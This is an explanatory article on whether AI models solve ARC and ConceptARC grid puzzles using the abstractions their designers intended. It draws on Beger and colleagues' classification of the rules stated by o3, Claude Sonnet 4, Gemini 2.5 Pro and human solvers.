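# Whether AI models solve abstraction puzzles using the abstractions humans intend

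## Grid puzzles and the rules their designers intend

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of 1,000 grid puzzles for testing abstract reasoning in people and computer programs. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published it in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few small grids of coloured squares and, beside each one, a changed version of it. The solver has to work out the change the pairs share and make it to a new grid. People can solve most of the puzzles without practice. AI systems did poorly on them until late 2024, when a new kind of language model began to reach human scores.

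Those scores count only right answers. A right answer shows that the solver found a rule that works on that grid, which may not be the rule the designer meant. This affects how to interpret the score, because Chollet built the puzzles to test a particular set of basic human concepts. A solver that relies on something else may fail if the puzzle changes slightly.

### How a task works

An ARC-style puzzle, called a task, begins with demonstrations, which are solved pairs of an input grid and an output grid. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) reports an average of 3.3 demonstrations per task, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on a later competition, reports a median of three. Most tasks then have one test grid, which is an input without its output, and a few have two or three.

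A grid can be any rectangle from a single cell up to 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver chooses the output grid's height and width and then the colour of every cell, without a set of possible answers to pick from.

Computer files store the colours as digits from 0 to 9. A small example in the developers' guide from ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs competitions on these puzzles, has three demonstrations. In one, a two-by-two grid holding a single 1 and three 0s turns into a grid of four 1s. The other two do the same with a 4 and with a 6. The test grid holds a single 8, so the answer is four 8s. According to the guide, the choice of colour for each digit is arbitrary. People normally see the coloured squares, while AI models usually get the digits as text. Digits have an order and a size, which gives models information the designers never meant to supply.

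An output grid counts as correct only if it matches the answer in shape and in the colour of every cell, so a 20-by-20 grid with 399 cells right scores the same as a blank one. Output-grid accuracy is the share of tasks with a perfect match. The number of attempts allowed varies. Chollet originally gave solvers three tries at each test grid, to allow for slight ambiguities and accidental mistakes. The current rules, on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, require two answers to each test grid and give full credit if either is right. Some studies allow only one answer.

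### What Chollet wanted to measure

Chollet's starting point was a complaint about how researchers compare machines with people. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and we can safely infer a general ability to learn. The same inference fails for a chess program, whose makers can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. Chollet therefore proposed to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The full definition draws on algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs, but Chollet also gives a schematic version. Each task contributes roughly

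(skill × generalization) ÷ (priors + experience)

to the total. Priors are what the system knows before it starts, experience is what it takes in while learning, and generalization is how far the task goes beyond what priors and experience already cover. Of two systems that reach the same skill on the same tasks, the one that needed less to get there is the more intelligent.

Chollet designed ARC to hold the denominator of that fraction, experience and priors, steady. Each task gives the solver very little experience, only about three demonstrations, and the tasks in the evaluation set are meant to be new to both the solver and its developers. Chollet tried to limit priors to core knowledge, the basic notions that developmental psychologists think people have from infancy. These cover objects (they hang together, persist when hidden, and affect each other by contact), small numbers and counting,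 and elementary geometry such as symmetry, containment and straight lines. They also include goal-directed action, though Chollet thought solvers might manage without it. Language and facts about the world are excluded. Chollet conceded that psychologists have not settled what innate knowledge consists of, and that ARC may not capture it well.

A handful of examples always fits more than one rule, so the solver also needs some way to choose among them. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) includes a simplicity principle among ARC's assumptions: a simple combination of core notions that fits the demonstrations is a better description than a complicated one. In sketching how a program might solve ARC, Chollet also suggested simplicity as one criterion for ranking candidate rules, but did not expect the simplest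 rule that fits the demonstrations to carry over reliably to the test grid. Simplicity therefore helps most when the solver is already choosing among rules built from the right concepts.

### Two rules that fit the same demonstrations

Suppose each input in a task is a row of three cells and each output is a single cell. In the number encoding, the demonstrations are 2 5 8, which gives 5, and 1 4 6, which gives 4. The designer intended a spatial rule, "take the middle cell", but "take the second smallest number" fits both demonstrations just as well.

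| Row | Take the middle one | Take the second smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 5 8 (demonstration) | 5 | 5 |
| 1 4 6 (demonstration) | 4 | 4 |
| 2 6 9 (test) | 6 | 6 |
| 7 3 9 (test) | 3 | 7 |

If the test grid is 2 6 9, both rules give the correct answer, 6, so the answer doesn't show which rule the solver used. If the test grid is 7 3 9, the rules give different answers, and a solver that relied on the size of the digits incorrectly answers 7.

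How often the two rules agree depends on the order of the digits. Three different digits can be arranged in six orders, and only the rising and falling orders put the middle-sized digit in the middle cell. If the orders were drawn at random, the rules would agree on one row in three. Two demonstrations would both fit the wrong rule one time in nine, and three would all fit it one time in 27. But if a designer happens to write every row in rising order, as here, every demonstration fits the wrong rule, however many there are. The designer may not notice, because a person looking at red, grey and light blue squares sees no rising order.

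The row 7 3 9 doesn't rule out every rival rule either. "Take the second cell" also gives 3 there, and it fits both demonstrations. Separating that rule from the intended one requires a longer row. In 4 1 7 3 9, the middle cell is 7, the second cell is 1 and the second smallest digit is 3. Each new test grid rules out only some of the rivals.

Extra attempts make it even harder to tell from a score whether a solver understood the task. If two attempts are allowed, a solver that cannot decide between the middle number and the second smallest can submit both 3 and 7 for the row 7 3 9, and it scores the same as one that understood the task.

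A solver that has worked out the intended rule can still make mistakes in applying it. Given 7 3 9, it might return a row of three 3s instead of a single cell. If it is working from a picture, it might misread the green square and give another colour. Both answers score zero, as does the 7 that comes from the wrong rule.

The example is a tidied version of a real one. Beger and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a task whose intended rule was to pick out the colour in the middle of the row, and asked the model to state its rule. Its output grid was correct, but the rule it described was to find the digits that occurred least often, sort them by size and take the second smallest.

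### A set of puzzles organized by concept

A solver that gets a counting task right may have counted, or it may have found another rule that happened to work on that grid. Testing the same idea many times makes such a lucky rule less likely to pass. Chollet's collection is badly suited to this because its tasks are all different and nobody arranged them by concept. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduces a new set of tasks in the same format to make this kind of testing possible.

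ConceptARC covers 16 concepts, among them inside and outside, above and below, counting, copying, and same and different. For each concept the designers wrote ten tasks by hand, each with three test grids, which makes 160 tasks and 480 test cases. (Beger and colleagues count each test case as a task, so they report 480 tasks.) The ten tasks for a concept use it in quite different ways. In one of the tasks on sameness, the solver keeps only the objects that share a shape. In another it keeps the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides each grid into two halves, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical and only the left one if they are not. A trick that works on one of these tasks is unlikely to work on the rest. Having three test grids per task also makes a trick less likely to succeed. If the rows in the earlier example came in random order, the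 second-smallest rule would solve any one test grid a third of the time, but all three only once in 27.

The designers also made the tasks easy for people, partly because many of Chollet's are hard enough to hide progress by machines. They tested 415 people, each on about 17 tasks, with three tries at each test grid. Average accuracy was above 90% on 11 of the 16 concepts and lowest, at 83%, on tasks about order. The scores reflect people who were paying attention, because they exclude 67 participants who failed very simple tasks or wrote nonsense when asked to explain a solution. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored below 30% on all but one concept.

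When people made mistakes, their answers often showed that they had still understood the rule. Moskvichev and colleagues show one participant who had to copy an object into a blue rectangle and did so perfectly, but deleted the original. Another correctly extended a line to the edge of the grid, but also thickened the object it came from into a solid block. Both attempts scored zero. Other errors were less informative, such as grids one row too large or blank grids from people who had given up.

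ConceptARC's designers found that a small number of its tasks have more than one reasonable answer, and that a solver can get a few right by a shortcut such as copying the input unchanged. They argue that no shortcut is likely to solve most of a concept's ten tasks. That argument is sound for a solver's total score on a concept, but it doesn't establish how the solver reached any single right answer.

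### The o3 result and the claims about it

Few people worried about which rules models used to reach right answers while models gave so few of them. On ARC itself, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. ARC Prize had tested a pre-release version, now known as o3-preview, on 100 tasks that it had kept off the public internet. The model scored 76% with six runs per task and 88% with 1,024. People average 64% on a somewhat easier public set, according to an earlier study cited by Beger and colleagues. The original ARC is now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from harder successors.

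ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), written by Chollet, called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and described o3 as able to adapt to tasks it had never met before. It did not call the model generally intelligent, because o3 still failed some very easy tasks. It also disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of ARC's public training tasks. This gave the model more practice with the format than Chollet's design assumes a solver needs, though it does not mean the model had seen the test tasks.

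A day after the announcement, Melanie Mitchell, one of ConceptARC's designers, asked in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) whether o3 was solving the tasks with the kind of abstraction ARC was meant to measure. Mitchell recalled a neural network that had learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. The network scored very well, but its performance collapsed when other researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had apparently learned which moves to make for which patterns of pixels, without any concept of a paddle or a ball. High scores on ARC could in principle have a similar basis, and neither the scores nor what OpenAI had disclosed about o3 ruled that out.

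The o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 was a different model and did worse on these puzzles. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). By December 2026, four teams had passed 85% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

### Performance and competence

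Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when called on to use that knowledge. A score measures performance and may not reflect competence. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky. A native English speaker might say "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the right form. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall.

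Performance can overstate or understate competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give the examples of a student who cheats and passes, and a student who knows the material but fails because of nerves. They define both terms without referring to a machine's knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that AI researchers apply the distinction almost entirely in one direction, doubting that a model's successes show competence but accepting its failures as evidence that it lacks competence.

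Failures also need careful interpretation. o3-preview's score rose from 76% to 88% when the same model was allowed more runs, so at least some of its failures at the lower setting were not failures of capacity. Test conditions can also favour one side of a comparison. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people often get instructions and practice trials that models do not. Participants in the ConceptARC study, for example, had two practice tasks with unlimited attempts.

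For ARC-style tasks, Beger and colleagues define performance as the test score and competence as the general ability the test is meant to measure, which here is abstract reasoning with core knowledge. This is narrower than Millière and Rathkopf's definition. The second-smallest rule falls short under both definitions because it fails on 7 3 9. The definitions could differ on a rule that never fails but looks nothing like a person's, and it is disputed whether the designer's rule should be the standard in such a case. To find out which rules were behind the scores, Beger and colleagues had each model write down its rule along with its grid.

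## Sorting the rules that models and people state

Beger and colleagues tested three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model attempted all 480 ConceptARC test cases. The team read the models' rules and compared them with rules that people had written for the same puzzles. The paper came out in October 2025 as *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* and was retitled in a later revision.

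### Asking for a rule and a grid together

The models received each test case in a separate request, so nothing carried over between them. The team used a prompt similar to the one ARC Prize had used with o3-preview, and asked for a short record with the transformation rule in words followed by the output grid in digits. The rule is therefore part of the model's answer, and the team did not classify the reasoning the models produced before answering. A model may not have used the rule it stated, but in over 90% of the cases the team examined, the rule described the accompanying grid.

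Each model had one attempt at each test case. o3 ran at low and medium reasoning effort. Claude and Gemini ran with a budget of 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which roughly matches o3's medium setting. The models worked with and without the ability to write and run Python, and received the grids as text or as images. Accuracy was far lower with images. The team classified o3's rules under all these conditions, but Claude's and Gemini's only at medium effort with Python.

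Moskvichev and colleagues collected the human rules for their 2023 ConceptARC study but did not publish them. At least eight people tried each test grid, except for one that seven people tried. Participants described their rule only after solving the puzzle, so no human rules exist for wrong answers. To match the models' single attempt, Beger and colleagues used only the first of each person's three tries, and 73% of those were correct.

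Participants therefore already knew that their solutions worked when they wrote their rules, whereas models had to state theirs with no feedback. The human data also leave out participants whom Moskvichev and colleagues had excluded for giving nonsensical explanations. Both differences probably make the human rules look somewhat better.

### Three classes of rule

The team put each rule into one of three classes. An intended rule fits all the demonstrations and uses the concept the designers had in mind. A correct-unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but does not use that concept. An incorrect rule fails on at least one demonstration.

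Three models' rules for one task fell into all three categories. The intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude's rule was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions, which is the intended rule in slightly different words. Gemini's was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit that stood for each shape's colour, and remove the first two on the list. This worked on every demonstration, so the team classified it as correct-unintended. o3's rule was to remove every shape of the smallest size, which was incorrect because it did not fit all the demonstrations.

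A rule's class depends only on the demonstrations and the concept, not on whether the output grid was right. Gemini's rule fit every demonstration but still gave a wrong grid. *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, a preliminary study by Beger, Fu and colleagues that covers only o3, gives an example of the reverse, from a task where the solver again had to remove the top and bottom shapes. o3's rule was to delete every region that touched the edge of the grid. The rule fails on two of the demonstrations, but o3's output grid was correct.

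Sorting the rules took human judgment, and Beger and colleagues know of no program that could do it usefully. One team member compared each rule with the designers' statement of the intended rule and chose a class. A second member reviewed the choice. If they disagreed or were unsure, the team discussed the rule until everyone agreed. The team did not classify rules that were missing or too unclear to judge.

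To find out how much the labels depended on who assigned them, four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules. These came from 48 test cases, with one rule each from o3, Claude, Gemini and a human participant. On average, two annotators agreed on 84.8% of the rules. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, because people who often choose the same common label will sometimes match without thinking alike. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

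kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa was 0.70, which implies chance agreement of about 49%. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

Two annotators working alone thus disagreed on about 29 of the 192 rules. The second review and the discussions should have removed some of these errors from the final labels, but they would not remove a bias that the whole team shared, such as a strict view of what counts as the intended concept. Two of ConceptARC's three designers, Moskvichev and Mitchell, were on the team. Their presence helps the team know what a task was meant to test, but it makes the labels less independent of the designers' views.

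### The rules behind right grids

The main comparison uses text grids, medium effort and Python. The last four columns of the table sort each solver's correct grids by the kind of rule the solver stated with them.

| Solver | Output-grid accuracy | Intended rule | Correct-unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
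| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but a little over 27% of its correct grids came with a correct-unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. Many of the models' unintended rules relied on the digits that stood for colours or on the positions of single cells.

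Accuracy also depends on how much of the grid the solver has to write out. o3 scored higher than people on counting tasks (80% to 61%) but lower on tasks about cleaning up a picture (47% to 89%). The answer to a counting task is often just a short row or column, while a cleanup task requires the solver to delete stray cells and reproduce everything else without a mistake. A low score on cleanup tasks may therefore be weak evidence of whether the solver found the rule.

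### The human rules that nobody could classify

The gap between models and people depends heavily on the 18.8% of human rules in the unclassified column. In these cases, participants solved the puzzle on the first try but left no rule or wrote something the team could not interpret. The 7% figure includes these cases in the total but does not count them as misses.

Leaving out the unclassified rules gives people an intended share of 91.1%, far above any model. The poster for the preliminary study rounds this to 90% for people, against 70% for o3. Counting every unclassified rule as a miss gives people 74.0%, barely above o3's 72.7% and below Claude's 80.3%. The share of people's correct grids that came without an intended rule would then be 26% instead of 7%.

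The truth is probably closer to the higher figure. Some people who solved a puzzle and then typed something useless surely understood it and just didn't want to write out the rule, whereas the prompt always requires a model to state one. People would match Claude's share if only a third of their unclassified rules were intended ones, which seems a modest assumption. Still, some of the unclear answers may come from people who had an odd or half-formed idea and got lucky. The data support the claim that people relied on intended rules at least as often as o3 did when both got the grid right, but they don't establish that the difference was as large as 20 points.

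People also saw colours, so they had no digits to build a rule on. Nobody has tested whether people would use the same numerical patterns as the models if they worked from text. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that they are disputing other researchers' use of high scores on the text version as evidence that models reason with humanlike abstractions. They argue that the models' stated rules undermine that inference whatever people would do with digits.

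### Intended rules across all test cases

Right grids alone give an incomplete picture of what the models understood. Beger and colleagues also report the rule classes for wrong grids, so totals can be calculated for all 480 test cases. For example, o3 stated an intended rule for 72.7% of its 363 right grids (264) and 9.4% of its 117 wrong grids (11), for a total of 275. All the totals in the next table are calculated this way from the published percentages.

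| Rule stated | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 275 (57.3%) | 276 (57.5%) | 221 (46.0%) |
| Correct-unintended | 137 (28.5%) | 70 (14.6%) | 105 (21.9%) |
| Incorrect | 65 (13.5%) | 102 (21.3%) | 147 (30.6%) |
| Unclassified | 3 (0.6%) | 32 (6.7%) | 7 (1.5%) |
| Right grids, with any rule | 363 (75.6%) | 264 (55.0%) | 290 (60.4%) |

o3 and Claude stated the intended rule almost equally often, on about 57% of test cases, although o3's accuracy was 20 points higher. The same ability to find the intended rule can thus go with very different scores.

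About half of o3's 99-grid lead over Claude reflects a better ability to carry out the intended rule, and the other half reflects success with rules that the designers did not intend. Claude stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid 64 times, against 11 for o3, which accounts for 52 of the 99 grids. Another 51 come from right grids that accompanied correct-unintended rules, of which o3 had 76 and Claude 25. The other two classes slightly favour Claude.

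Some of Claude's grids counted as wrong only because it put brackets around each row or separated rows with slashes or commas. Accepting these grids would raise its accuracy with Python from 55.0% to 59.2%. Without Python, its accuracy would rise from 60.2% to 72.5%, almost level with people. o3's scores at medium effort would not change. A strict format requirement can therefore lower some models' scores much more than others', even when their answers are otherwise correct.

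In the totals, o3's test grid was right 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, 55% when it stated a correct-unintended rule, and 35% when it stated an incorrect one. Gemini's figures were 95%, 54% and 16%, and Claude's were 77%, 36% and 24%. So when models stated a rule that fit every demonstration but missed the concept, their test grids were wrong about half the time or more. Task difficulty may explain part of this, since a hard task could lead a model both to an unintended rule and to a badly drawn grid. But even someone interested only in right answers has a reason to care which rule a model found.

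A stricter score would count a test case as solved only if the grid was right and the rule was the intended one. o3 would then score 55%, and Claude and Gemini 44% each. People would score 54% if every unclassified rule counted as unintended, and about 67% if those rules were intended as often as the classified ones. o3 would lose the lead over people that it has in accuracy alone, but it would still be close to the bottom of the human range.

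### More reasoning and Python

o3 is the only model whose rules the team classified at two levels of effort, both with and without Python. The rule shares below are again derived totals for all 480 test cases in text form. They leave out the few unclassified rules.

| o3's setting | Output-grid accuracy | Intended | Correct-unintended | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 68.3% | 53.5% | 20.6% | 24.6% |
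| Medium effort | 77.1% | 54.6% | 28.3% | 16.9% |
| Low effort with Python | 67.9% | 47.9% | 27.7% | 20.8% |
| Medium effort with Python | 75.6% | 57.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |

Without Python, o3 got 42 more grids right at medium effort than at low effort, a gain of almost nine points. The number of intended rules rose by only five, from 257 to 262, while correct-unintended rules rose by 37 and incorrect ones fell by 37. The extra reasoning mostly produced more rules that fit the demonstrations without using the designers' concept. The score alone would therefore overstate how much o3 improved at finding the intended abstractions.

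With Python, by contrast, the same increase in effort raised the number of intended rules by 45 and the number of correct-unintended ones by only four. The first comparison therefore doesn't show that more reasoning generally leads to more shortcuts. Incorrect rules fell by about a third in both comparisons, which suggests that extra effort helps o3 find rules that fit the demonstrations. Whether those rules were the intended ones varied with the setting, though some of that variation may be chance because each setting had only one full run.

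Python did little to improve accuracy when the grids were text. o3's score changed by less than two points at either level of effort, while Claude's and Gemini's fell by more than five. At low effort, o3 stated 27 fewer intended rules with Python than without it and 34 more correct-unintended ones. At medium effort, it stated 13 more intended rules with Python, and the number of unintended ones hardly changed. Beger and colleagues conclude that effort matters more than Python for text. Python helped much more with images, probably because the models could use it to read the colours and positions of the cells.

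### What changes when a model tries again

The models' answers vary from run to run, so a single rule may not be typical. To measure this variation, Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the test cases, the three test grids from the first task for each of the 16 concepts. These runs used text and medium effort, without Python.

The overall rates were stable across the three runs. Intended rules made up 59.9% of o3's answers, 59.0% of Claude's and 56.1% of Gemini's, and accuracy was 74.3%, 61.1% and 68.8%, respectively. o3 and Claude again stated intended rules at almost the same rate despite their large difference in accuracy, so this similarity in the main results did not result from chance in one run or depend on Python.

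Individual answers were much less stable. Each model's rule fell into the same class on all three runs in only 54% to 56% of cases. If o3's class had been drawn at random on each run, in its overall proportions, all three would have matched in about 25% of cases. So the task influences which kind of rule o3 finds, but the kind still often varies between runs. Some of this variation may come from annotators labelling similar rules differently. That is unlikely to explain most of it, because two runs of the same model matched in only 66% to 71% of cases, whereas two annotators who read the same rule agreed about 85% of the time.

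This instability limits what we can say about a single example. When o3 gives a strange rule for a task, it may well give the intended one on the next run. The percentages describe how often a model tends to find each kind of rule, not a fixed method for each puzzle.

Repeated attempts also let a model cover more test cases. Beger and colleagues counted a test case as covered if a model stated the intended rule for it in any of its text answers. o3 covered 412 of the 480 test cases, or 86%, although it stated the intended rule for at most 57% in any single run. Claude covered 346 and Gemini 326. Together the three models covered 454. People covered 476, and the real number could be higher, because someone who drew a wrong grid may still have known the rule.

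The groups being compared had different numbers of chances. Each test grid had several human solvers, while o3 had at least four classified answers to each grid in text. The coverage numbers for Claude and Gemini are well above the 276 and 221 intended rules from their main run, so they must include answers from other runs. No data exist on how many tasks one person would cover after several attempts.

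Even so, coverage matters for judging competence. If competence means what a system can do under good conditions, as Millière and Rathkopf propose, then o3's 86% coverage may be a better guide than its 57%. In most cases where a given run missed the intended rule, o3 could state it on another run, but it did not reliably prefer that rule over the others that fit. For 26 test cases, none of the three models ever stated the intended rule, compared with four for people.

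### Newer models and the rules behind wrong answers

All three models have stronger successors, but Beger and colleagues did not classify the rules of any newer model. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) had five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, write their rules as programs. The programs were right on 57% to 79% of ARC-AGI-1's training tasks, but the study did not sort the rules into intended and unintended ones. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested newer open models on 1,600 new tasks but scored only the output grids. They also caution that recent models may have seen the original ConceptARC tasks in training, because those tasks have been public since 2023.

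In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compare the rules of people and newer models, but they infer the rules from wrong answers instead of asking for them. This partly fills the gap left by the 2023 study, which has no human rules for wrong grids. The human answers come from more than 1,700 people who attempted the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

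The method starts with a program that carries out the intended rule. A language model receives this program and a person's wrong grid, and suggests small edits that might make the program produce that grid. The researchers run each edited program and keep it only if it reproduces the wrong grid exactly. For instance, if the intended rule is to colour the least common object red and a person coloured the rightmost object instead, a small change to how the program picks its object reproduces the mistake. LeGris and colleagues found at least one such program for 49% of the human errors they examined, after filtering out answers that looked like slips or defaults.

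They then ran the programs on the demonstrations. Of the human errors they could reproduce, about 77% matched programs that fit none of the demonstrations, 21% matched programs that fit some, and 1.7% matched programs that fit all. Programs that fit only some of the demonstrations often fit the first ones on the screen. On the training tasks, 41% of the errors in this group matched programs that fit the first demonstrations, and 17% matched programs that fit the last ones. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people often work through the examples in order and settle on a rule before checking it against all of them. The errors matching programs that fit no demonstrations are harder to interpret. Few people would knowingly adopt a rule that contradicts every demonstration, so some of these programs may describe mistakes in carrying out a better rule.

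The models in this comparison were Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, which solved 81% of the training tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which solved 25% at low effort and 72% at high effort. People solved 60% on one attempt. The researchers compared errors on the 56 tasks where people and every version of the models made at least one. For GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, 20% of the reproduced errors matched programs that fit some of the demonstrations, and 3% matched programs that fit all of them. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 40% and 7%.

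A program that fits every demonstration but gives a wrong grid corresponds to a correct-unintended rule in the earlier study. In that study, 52% of o3's wrong grids at medium effort with Python came with such a rule, far more than 7%. The tasks were different, but the method behind the 7% figure probably explains much of the gap. It finds only rules that are a few edits away from the intended program, so it would often miss a rule built on another idea, such as the order of the colour digits. The figure for people could be too low for the same reason.

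Despite this difference, both studies show that as models get better at fitting the demonstrations, a larger share of their remaining errors comes from rules that the demonstrations alone cannot exclude. In the later study, programs that fit every demonstration were much more common among the errors of the two most accurate versions, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B at high effort. In the earlier study, the share of o3's wrong grids that came with a correct-unintended rule rose from 24% at low effort to 48% at medium effort, both without Python.

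## The kinds of unintended rule that models find

Some unintended rules work only because of a coincidence in the demonstrations and fail on the next grid. Others are so close to the designer's concept that they would work on most grids anyone is likely to draw. Beger and colleagues describe six kinds that recurred in the ConceptARC rules. The kinds overlap, and some rules belong to none of them because they exploit a quirk of a single task. Every example below fits all of its task's demonstrations.

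### Colour codes treated as numbers

When models worked from text, they often built rules on the size of the colour digits or on whether the digits were odd or even. In one task about above and below, each grid has a main colour and a second colour that sits out of place. The designers meant solvers to notice the second colour's position. o3's rule was to take the colour with the larger number and, for each of its cells, paint over any cells of the other colour directly above in the same column. The rule fit both demonstrations because the out-of-place colour happened to have the larger number in each. If the two colours were swapped, a person would see the same puzzle, but o3's rule would start from the wrong colour.

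Coincidences like this are likely when a task has so few demonstrations. Suppose a designer picks two colours at random for each grid. Over two demonstrations, the out-of-place colour will have the larger number both times in a quarter of tasks, and the smaller number both times in another quarter. A rule based on the size of the digits therefore fits half of these tasks, but when it fits, it picks the right colour on only half of the test grids. With a third demonstration, such a rule fits only a quarter of tasks. Beger and colleagues found that digit rules seemed most common where the solver has to select or overwrite a colour because of its position.

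### Neighbouring cells in place of objects

People tend to see a grid as a set of objects, but many of the models' rules treat each cell separately, based on the cells next to it. For a task about inside and outside, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule turned a magenta cell black if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. The rule is sensible because a cell in the open touches background that runs to the edge, while a cell inside another shape touches only the background that the shape seals off. But if a solid three-by-three magenta square lay in the open, only its eight outer cells would turn black. The centre would stay magenta because it touches only magenta cells.

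o3 used a similar method on a task about cleaning up a picture. Its rule gave each cell the most common colour among the four cells above, below, left and right of it. A stray cell in the middle of a solid block has four neighbours of the block's colour, so the rule repairs the block. The end of a line one cell wide, however, has three background neighbours, so the rule would shorten the line at both ends. It has no way to tell a small object from a stray mark.

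### Features that usually accompany the concept

One task asks the solver to find the shape at the bottom of a pile. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to pick the colour with the lowest density, defined as the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. Shapes higher in the pile hide parts of the bottom shape, which leaves gaps in it and lowers its density.

Beger and colleagues note that this rule would also have worked on the task's other two test grids. The rule works mostly because overlap really does lower the covered shape's density, so extra test grids are less likely to catch it than a rule that works by luck. It fails only in particular arrangements, such as when a plus sign of five cells lies on top of a solid four-by-four square. The plus sign fills 5/9 of its three-by-three rectangle, or about 56%, while 11 of the square's 16 cells remain visible,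 or about 69%. The rule would then wrongly pick the plus sign as the bottom shape.

In another example, from the poster for the earlier o3 study by Beger and colleagues, the task is to list the colours of nested shapes from the outside in. o3's rule listed them from the most to the least frequent. The two orders usually agree, because an outer ring usually has more cells than whatever is inside it. But a seven-by-seven ring one cell thick has 24 cells, and a solid five-by-five square inside it has 25, so o3's rule would list the inner colour first.

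A solver that relies on features like these could do well on many new grids, as long as the designer kept drawing similar shapes. This kind of rule is therefore the hardest to detect by checking answers alone.

### Long procedures, separate cases and lucky guesses

In a task about extracting objects, the input repeats a pattern and the output shows it once. o3's rule for this was a long procedure:

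1. Treat the most common colour as background, delete its cells from every row and close the gaps.
2. In each row, find the shortest run of cells that gives the whole row when repeated.
3. Cut or extend every row to the longest of those runs, and drop empty rows.
4. Find the shortest block of rows that repeats down the grid, and keep the first copy.

With 0 as background, the row 0 3 4 0 3 4 first becomes 3 4 3 4 and then 3 4, one copy of the pattern. The procedure fails when the object itself contains repetition. If the grid repeated a solid two-by-two green square, every row would shrink to one green cell and, because the rows would then match, the output would be a single green cell. The procedure would also close up any background-coloured hole in an object. Beger and colleagues suggest that models resort to such procedures after simpler patterns fail. o3 was working from an image here,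 so this rule was not prompted by the digits in the text version.

Other rules list separate cases. In one task about completing shapes, a grey template shows what form the coloured cells should take. o3's rule did not use the template. It deleted the most common colour, which happened to be grey in every demonstration, and then chose the final shape by the number of coloured cells. The rule would fail on a new grid if no demonstration had the same number of coloured cells, or if the template were too small for grey to be the most common colour. Anyone can write a list with one case per demonstration for any puzzle, so a list that fits is no evidence that the solver found a pattern.

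Sometimes the demonstrations leave so few plausible outputs that a solver can guess. In a task about horizontal and vertical, the answer seems to need a cyan line either along the top or down the right side, depending on the direction of the coloured shapes. o3's rule instead based the choice on whether the grid already contained a cyan cell. This is unrelated to direction, so the rule would give the right answer about half the time. A solver guessing between two outputs would get all three of a task's test grids right one time in eight.

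### Where unintended rules gather

When the models worked from text and stated a rule that fit every demonstration, the rule was unintended in about 30% of cases. The share varied a lot between concepts, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. It was highest, at 70.6%, for top and bottom in three dimensions, which covers the stacked shapes. Cleaning up came next at 52.3%, followed by horizontal and vertical at 45.1%. Each concept has only 30 test cases, so these shares are less precise than the overall figure.

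The first two concepts seem to require recognizing whole objects. A solver has to treat the visible pieces as parts of a larger shape to see that one shape lies under another, and it has to know which cells belong together to clean up a picture. Beger and colleagues report that few of the models' rules for stacked shapes mentioned a third dimension. Most used density or the overlap between the rectangles enclosing the shapes. In cleaning tasks, models often recognized simple patterns such as alternating lines but had trouble with individual objects.

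Models also used the same few techniques across many concepts. They drew rectangles around shapes, checked which cells touched, and traced paths to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues describe these techniques as a general-purpose toolbox. They can fit a few demonstrations of almost any concept, which may explain why a model can state a fitting rule for a concept it handles badly.

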